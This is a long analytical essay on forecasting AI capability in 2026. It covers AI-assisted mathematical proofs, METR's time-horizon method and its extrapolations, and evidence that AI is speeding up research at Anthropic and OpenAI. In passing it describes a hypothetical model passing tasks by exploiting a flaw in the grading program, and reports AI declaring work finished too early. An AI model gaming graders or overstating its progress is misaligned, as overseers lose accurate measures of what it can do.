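Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof of some 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. TechRadar reports that several people have since used AI to find possible flaws in it. If Masullo can fix them, he will have solved the problem at roughly the same time as Claude and Alpöge.

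### Other claims from the same autumn

A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept an easy proof, since 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on, but the original problem would still be unsolved.

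This matters for a result that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced on 23 November. Each company claimed to have proved that two classes of algebraic problems, called VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Lean accepted the proofs. But whether the formal statements match the mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers", according to Anthropic's own paper, as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had written and vetted its formal statement beforehand.

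Physics has no tool like Lean for checking whether a theory describes the world. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. The theory could be wrong about gravity even if every equation follows from the one before.

The result OpenAI claimed in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was also a joint effort. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that the paper lists OpenAI as author but credits mathematicians alongside the AI. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

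| Claim | Made by | State of the checks, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Formally verified, and people vetted the statement; no full explanation in words yet |
| VP and VNP differ | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Lean accepts both proofs; in Anthropic's case only AI has judged the wording of the statements |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, then Alpöge and Buckmaster | The European Mathematical Society said in September that it "may finally have been resolved" |
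| Placing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | Nathaniel Craig with Astra | Partly formalised in Lean; Craig calls it an answer in principle, with major questions open |
| Quantum theory of gravity | Chandrasekaran with Astra | Unverified, and physicists dispute it |

Companies also choose which successes to announce. According to Infobae, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have been working on ever harder problems to demonstrate what their models can do. We hear much less about how many problems the same models tried and failed to solve.

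### Uneven ability

People who are good at very hard mental work, such as proving great theorems, are usually at least adequate at ordinary work, such as organising a birthday party. AI's abilities are much less closely linked, so judging it by its results on hard problems misleads us about its other abilities.

Planned Obsolescence has a useful set of examples. In January 2026 its author chose ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would manage each by the end of the year, 80% for the easier ones and 20% for the harder ones. This is how they stood on 13 August:

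| Task | Chance given in January | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon* or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph request | 80% | Close |
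| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst ones on sale | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 mathematical olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue | 20% | Arguable |

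The last entry is arguable. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that formal checkers accepted, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. In the summer of 2026, AI was better than nearly everybody at olympiad mathematics but had not yet planned a wedding, which couples with no special training do all the time. The author thinks companies have a strong incentive to offer AI wedding planning, so its absence probably means that the technology isn't reliable enough. The tests covered more than one model, and the list was made three months before the Riemann proof, though proving the hypothesis wouldn't obviously make AI better at planning weddings.

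The list probably makes AI look better than it is. The author admits to picking tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. But AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the author had predicted.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI's uneven ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Scoring only the engineering would have given the false impression that AI could do the whole job. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which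 may have made them harder to please.

### Is something essential missing?

Some researchers think that AI's failures at ordinary work share a cause that more of the same training won't remove. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that AI needs a model of the world, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the effects of its actions. He calls large language models, the technology behind Claude and GPT, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Infobae reports that he wrote after the Riemann proof that progress in areas where a computer can grade the answers does not carry over to work that needs experiments in the real world.

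He has in mind a kind of training in which a company lets a model attempt a maths problem thousands of times, has a program mark each attempt, and trains the model to do more of whatever worked. Nobody can train a model to plan weddings this way, because each wedding takes months, happens once, and gets no score. If AI improves mainly where this kind of training is possible, it could surpass every mathematician and still be a mediocre event planner.

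Others focus on how models learn. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models can't learn something new and remember it. Patel had made a similar argument that summer, and estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as people do by 2032. Gary Marcus doubts that current models generalise reliably to unfamiliar situations, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI.

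Some of the critics' arguments have weakened this year. One of Marcus's five tests for AGI was turning written proofs into symbolic form, and Claude now routinely helps to do that. *Pokémon* also tests learning, because a model that plays it without special training has to work things out and use them hours later. Claude Opus 4.7 took months and about 112,000 steps to finish one *Pokémon* game in the spring. In June, Claude Fable finished another in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence considers not far from a ten-year-old's pace. However, this is learning within one long session, and it doesn't show that a model could remember a colleague's advice a month later.

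AI compares less well with people at *Slay the Spire 2*. Agents in one project won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 games two levels higher. A top player would do far better after 50 hours. The agents probably had less practice than that player, which may explain some of the gap.

Another reply is that something is missing, but that this won't delay progress much. If AI can soon do AI research, it can look for what is missing itself. Along these lines, thezvi argues that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would quickly develop AI that can do all white-collar work. The argument fails if finding what is missing takes the same judgement that AI lacks, and the rejected NeurIPS results are weak evidence that it might.

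How much the missing capability matters depends mostly on whether skill at problems with checkable answers transfers to problems without them. The persuasion study suggests that AI can excel outside mathematics and programming. But persuasion also gives a quick, measurable result, so LeCun could accept the study and keep his view. Understanding AI leaves the question open, which seems right to me on this evidence.

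In November, some people nevertheless moved their forecasts to earlier dates. thezvi lists Patel among those who did so after METR's report on Anthropic, and VentureBeat reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades. METR found that AI development had sped up, which is a good reason to expect any missing capability to arrive sooner, but it doesn't show that AI can already learn a job.

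### How much of the almost-all-humans stage AI has reached

Nobody can give this as a percentage because there is still no agreed list of cognitive tasks. The ten tasks in the table above can't serve as that list, since the author chose them to be near the limit of what AI could do.

The evidence supports a rough division by type of task. On short tasks with complete instructions and a checkable result, AI probably already outperforms almost all adults, and often most professionals. It is well past that point in mathematics and much programming. For projects that run for days or weeks and depend on other people, which make up a large share of paid mental work, the available results are either poor or too old to settle the matter.

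Much of the rest of what people do has no score. None of the tests described here requires AI to teach a class for a term, manage a team through a bad year, or start a new job and improve at it by the second month. Of the results above, only those on the ARC puzzles come with scores from a broad sample of ordinary adults, and these puzzles, which consist of colour grids and small video games, cover only a small part of what those adults can do.

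## Dates inferred from the length of tasks AI can complete

If AI does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, forecasters can try to estimate when it will outperform almost all humans by measuring how fast the length of tasks it can complete is growing and extending that trend. METR began publishing such measurements in March 2025, and many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, rely on them.

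### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. "Length" means how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the AI spends on it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. People with the right expertise do each task while METR times them. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates it.
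2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records which ones it completes.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

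METR uses task length because it predicts failure well. In 2025, models completed nearly all of the shortest tasks but succeeded less often on tasks that took experts longer. METR thinks that AI agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

### The series so far

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
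| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR (2026) calculated 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. METR's previous, smaller set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Later estimates are mostly around four months.

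In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. They added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

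### Extending the trend

A full-time employee works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete must double 3.4 times to reach a work-month and 7 times to reach a work-year. For an 80% success rate, the starting point is only 3 hours and 6 minutes, METR's figure for the same model.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Work-month, doubling every 4 months | Work-month, every 7 months | Work-year, every 4 months | Work-year, every 7 months |
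|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |

With METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in January 2027 and a work-year in November 2027.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% costs about 2.4 doublings, which delays each date by 9 to 17 months. The delay could easily be longer, because the gap between the two horizons varies by model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and just 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. (METR later raised the first figure to the one in the table of models.)

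All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year around the end of 2027 instead of mid-2028. One reason to expect doublings to speed up is that an AI that notices and repairs all its own mistakes could keep working indefinitely, so further doublings should get easier at some point.

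### How reliable the measurements are

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough to test the latest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The newer set also has few tasks that the latest models fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, so the extrapolation starts at the limit of what METR can measure.

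The uncertainty is already large below that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a spread of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the faster pace.

With so few long tasks, cheating can also change a score noticeably. Suppose a model passes six of the ten longest tasks, two of them by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks the answers. Its success rate on those ten tasks is 60% if METR counts the two as successes, and 40% if it counts them as failures. Counting them as failures therefore lowers the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

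The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move the dates by about five months at the faster doubling time and eight months at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

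A more basic problem is that doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has the equal steps of a thermometer, so claims of "exponential" improvement may mislead.

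The time horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 hours for Mythos Preview in about 13 months. That is four doublings, at a rate faster than one every four months. Two noisy measurements can't establish a trend, but these give no sign of a slowdown above 30 minutes. They therefore don't support the possibility, raised by Fithian's result, that an easy stretch, now over, inflated the trend since 2023.

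### What length would match a professional

No single length works for every job. A radiologist reads a scan in minutes, so accuracy matters more there than stamina. A historian may spend three years on a book. A sensible threshold might be the longest stretch that a professional normally works before somebody else checks the result, which is days or weeks in many office jobs and can be a year in research. (The AI Futures Project has to choose a length for its automated coder too.)

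Since employers want reliable work, 80% success looks like a more natural standard than 50%. But people fail too, and METR leaves out their failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. ErnestScribbler found that including those attempts raises AI's horizons by 28% to 47%.

The people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the particular problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the exact field might be as much as ten times faster. If so, a task that takes such an expert a month would count as about 1,670 hours on METR's scale, close to a work-year. The work-year dates are therefore the better guide for comparing AI with experienced specialists, and at 80% success they run from spring 2029 to summer 2031.

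Even that would be a date for software, because most of METR's tasks are programming tasks with answers that a computer can check.

### Tasks that AI can check for itself

The length of the tasks AI can complete depends heavily on whether it can tell that it has gone wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The paper reports an earlier expectation of about four times.

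AI does so well on these tasks because it can write tests for the program it is building, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, so it rarely ruins the project. The same tests can score the AI's attempts during training.

Redwood Research tried this on two software projects that it thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. After one or two hours of human guidance on goals and methods, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was of low quality, and the AI tended to declare itself finished too early. It did much worse on an AI research task where the obvious improvements had already been made, making about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. It struggled to find good ideas and to decide which ones to pursue.

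The Riemann proof partly fits this pattern, because Claude could check its steps in Lean, but the proof also needed new ideas.

Redwood Research expected the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, with the 90% horizon still at hours or days. An AI could therefore have a one-year horizon on one kind of software and still be too unreliable for a week of ordinary engineering. Redwood Research also thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. It still raised its probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

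METR's November results also show a weakness in the models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another METR experiment measured progress in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI is the better value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Of the six AI models METR tried, the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR assumed that human work costs $150 an hour, so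 $3,300 pays for 22 hours. The contest has a clear score, but most of the effort goes into ideas that fail, so a clear score isn't enough to give AI a horizon of months.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on its own researchers' tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

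We can fit a curve like METR's to those figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). This gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. At 80% success, the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data, but the October value agrees with Naam's estimate of 16 minutes at OpenAI for that month. He puts Google at about nine minutes.

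The choice between 50% and 80% therefore matters far more here than on METR's tasks. If the 50% horizon at OpenAI keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a work-month in spring 2029. If the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did from March to October, it won't reach that length until around 2040. The second date is very fragile because it depends on a change of three or four minutes. Short tasks may fail for reasons that have little to do with AI's ability, such as vague instructions or broken tools, though Naam tries to adjust for these. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved.

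Naam concludes that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google, both at 80% success. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI estimates how long the work would take one of its own researchers, while METR times people who are new to the problem. If that explains a factor of ten, the most Naam allows, real work shortens the horizon by a further factor of three or four. Redwood Research had estimated a gap of two or three times between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies. A factor of three or four would delay the dates by about two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, which matters but doesn't make the extrapolation worthless.

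### Sudden jumps or a gradual rise

METR's method also affects how abrupt a change we should expect. With the curve for Mythos Preview, AI's success rate on a given task would rise from 5% to 95% in about ten doublings, or a little over three years at the faster pace. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes this pattern as a series of rapid surges, and warns that AI could take workers by surprise if it held across the economy.

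The MIT study, which Matthias Mertens led with Neil Thompson as senior author, covered thousands of real tasks from across the US economy, a far broader range than METR's, and had workers rate the results. It found a different pattern, in which AI's abilities were improving quickly but smoothly across many tasks, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026).

If the MIT study is right, a time horizon is a poor way to date the stage when AI outperforms almost all humans. An AI might complete 60% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 64-hour tasks. If its success rate rose by ten percentage points at every length, its 50% horizon would jump from 8 hours to 64, but its failure rate on eight-hour tasks would fall only from 50% to 40%. On that view, the date depends mainly on how often AI has to succeed, and much less on the length of the task.

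A gradual rise can still be fast. At two percentage points a month, AI would go from 50% success to 90% in 20 months. The study came out in April 2026, before the summer in which Amodei saw progress speed up, so it can't show whether the rise has stayed as smooth since.

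## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that progress will continue at its present pace. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace rises, and a straight extrapolation puts every later stage too late. For example, a stage that is four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 would be about two years and four months away at 1.7 times that pace. If the pace then doubled to 3.4 times after a year, the stage would be about 20 months away from the start.

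Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count the speed-up twice. The past year's growth already includes whatever AI contributed, so it would be wrong to calculate a doubling time from that year and then shorten it because AI is helping.

To avoid both mistakes, forecasters need to know how many times faster AI progress runs because AI takes part in the research (the AI-attributable acceleration), and whether that number is still rising. Until November 2026, the public had little evidence on either point except what the companies chose to publish.

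### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

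thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what its staff saw. They had test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and figures for computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

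The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR's conclusions do depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might hold progress back.

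Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other companies go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and increase the risks METR worries about, ETV Bharat reports. This argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge the evidence for themselves. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

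That judgement deserves some weight, partly because the result surprised the people who reached it. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text. They still disagree, but most of those who worked on the project now believe that the pace has roughly doubled.

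### How firm the doubling is

METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Its main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many test scores into a single number. Since October 2025 the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other choices of data and method give quite different answers:

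| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3 plausible) |

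The 1.4 is the hardest number in the table to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the recent growth isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do, which would make its series the better guide. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

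METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic increasing its training computing power faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. So the 80% applies to autumn 2026, and AI's average share over the whole year was probably lower.

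Benjamin Todd considered several of those other causes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Anthropic's Mythos model was the only sign of an acceleration. They included a fluke, a company catching up after lagging behind, and one unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't repeat at the same rate. As a test, Todd proposed that if the acceleration was real, Mythos should manage software tasks of around six hours with 80% success, but METR measured about three hours.

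The later models make a fluke less likely, and METR's finding on computing power is evidence against the large training run as the explanation. Catching up after a slow period is still a possible explanation. METR lists unusually low growth between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate may be too high.

A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated compared with a straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That change probably doesn't explain METR's result, because the first reasoning models came out during METR's baseline period. But another advance of the same kind could look like AI speeding up research.

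### From a doubled pace to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. Accelerations multiply, so we can split the doubling into a factor for AI and a factor for everything else:

- AI: 2^0.8, or about 1.74
- Everything else: 2^0.2, or about 1.15

Multiplied together, they give 2. (Adding instead, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, gives 1.8.)

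All the uncertainty in METR's figures carries over to this result. With the same 80% share, AI's factor is about 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.4 if the total is 3. If the total is 2 but AI accounts for only half of it, AI's factor is 1.4.

Even so, 1.7 was far above what Lifland and colleagues had expected. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. They calculate that 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and it was the biggest reason they moved their forecast dates.

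### Faster researchers and faster progress

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making researchers 1.7 times as productive (known as labor uplift). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more chips.

As an illustration, suppose that progress depends equally on labor and computing power:

pace = √(labor × computing power)

Effective labor and computing power both start at 1, and computing power stays at 1. If AI makes everyone 1.7 times as productive, the pace rises only to √1.7, or about 1.3. For the pace to reach 1.7, effective labor has to rise to 1.7², or about 2.9. Real research won't follow this formula exactly, but in any formula where computing power matters, the pace rises less than productivity does.

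Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the necessary uplift is higher still. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are another. If the training runs don't grow any faster, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.
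2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. With the square-root formula, a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and by now it may need to be around 10.

Her reasoning also changes our illustration. If algorithms and larger training runs each contributed half of the earlier progress, and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Squaring 2.4 gives a labor uplift of 5.8, twice the 2.9 we started with. We got the lower figure by treating all progress as the product of research.

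Cotra compares an uplift of ten to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This would speed up research more than adding nine colleagues for each researcher, because people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in order. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The evidence on how much AI actually speeds up research is weaker than this arithmetic. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research didn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers also read, plan and run experiments. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and under each of them coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that each line of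 code is as good and as concise as before. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase disappears. Others at METR disagree with him.

### What the companies measure

By Anthropic's index, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated the company's automation data and projects that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

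If 26% of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, they would finish everything only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold uplift would require AI to save a great deal of time on the other 74% too. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

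In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone, its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The milestone shows that AI has become useful for larger pieces of research, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI is progressing.

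Anthropic has published such figures, which at first sight contradict METR's. In August, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Six weeks later, METR put the pace at about double.

These estimates differ less than they seem to. thezvi gives the September card's estimate as *at least* 1.5, which is also the bottom of METR's confidence interval. Infobae explains that METR's central figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR's figure includes newer internal models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential, less cautious version of Anthropic's August statement. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure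 above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Brinsa reports METR's convincing suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The comparison periods may also differ. Cotra summarises the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR compares the current pace with the average over a 19-month period. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate in the earlier, pre-AI period was higher than that average, Anthropic could have doubled the average without reaching the threshold.

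Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The company's share-offering filing, published the same week, says only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

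### How much of this carries over to real research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data on the automation of AI research come mostly from tests of well-specified tasks and may not reflect what happens in practice. An index of such tasks could be rising quickly while AI improves much more slowly at the work that matters.

Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks barely rose between March and October, which supports this worry. If AI were transforming research at OpenAI, we might expect it to have become more reliable at that research. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, and AI can save researchers time even if it often fails. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the AI fails half the time and the person then does the task alone, the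 average is 1 hour 50 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast.

The same example shows why reliability still matters. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the average time falls to 56 minutes, which is 3.2 times as fast. If checking takes two hours, an AI that succeeds half the time makes the researcher slower. AI could therefore be speeding up research today even if the trend at 80% is flat, but a flat trend is a reason to doubt that AI will soon work without people.

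Self-reports can't settle how much AI speeds up AI research. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. Cotra finds the figure surprisingly close to her own estimate of about 10, but hers could easily be far too high or too low. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

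METR had already raised similar objections when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A controlled trial would be better, but trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) paid 57 software developers $50 an hour and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. As AI agents became popular during 2025, METR found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study. If the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it, the study will underestimate how much AI helps.

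### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of AI research could start a runaway acceleration or be a one-time gain, depending on whether better AI increases research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

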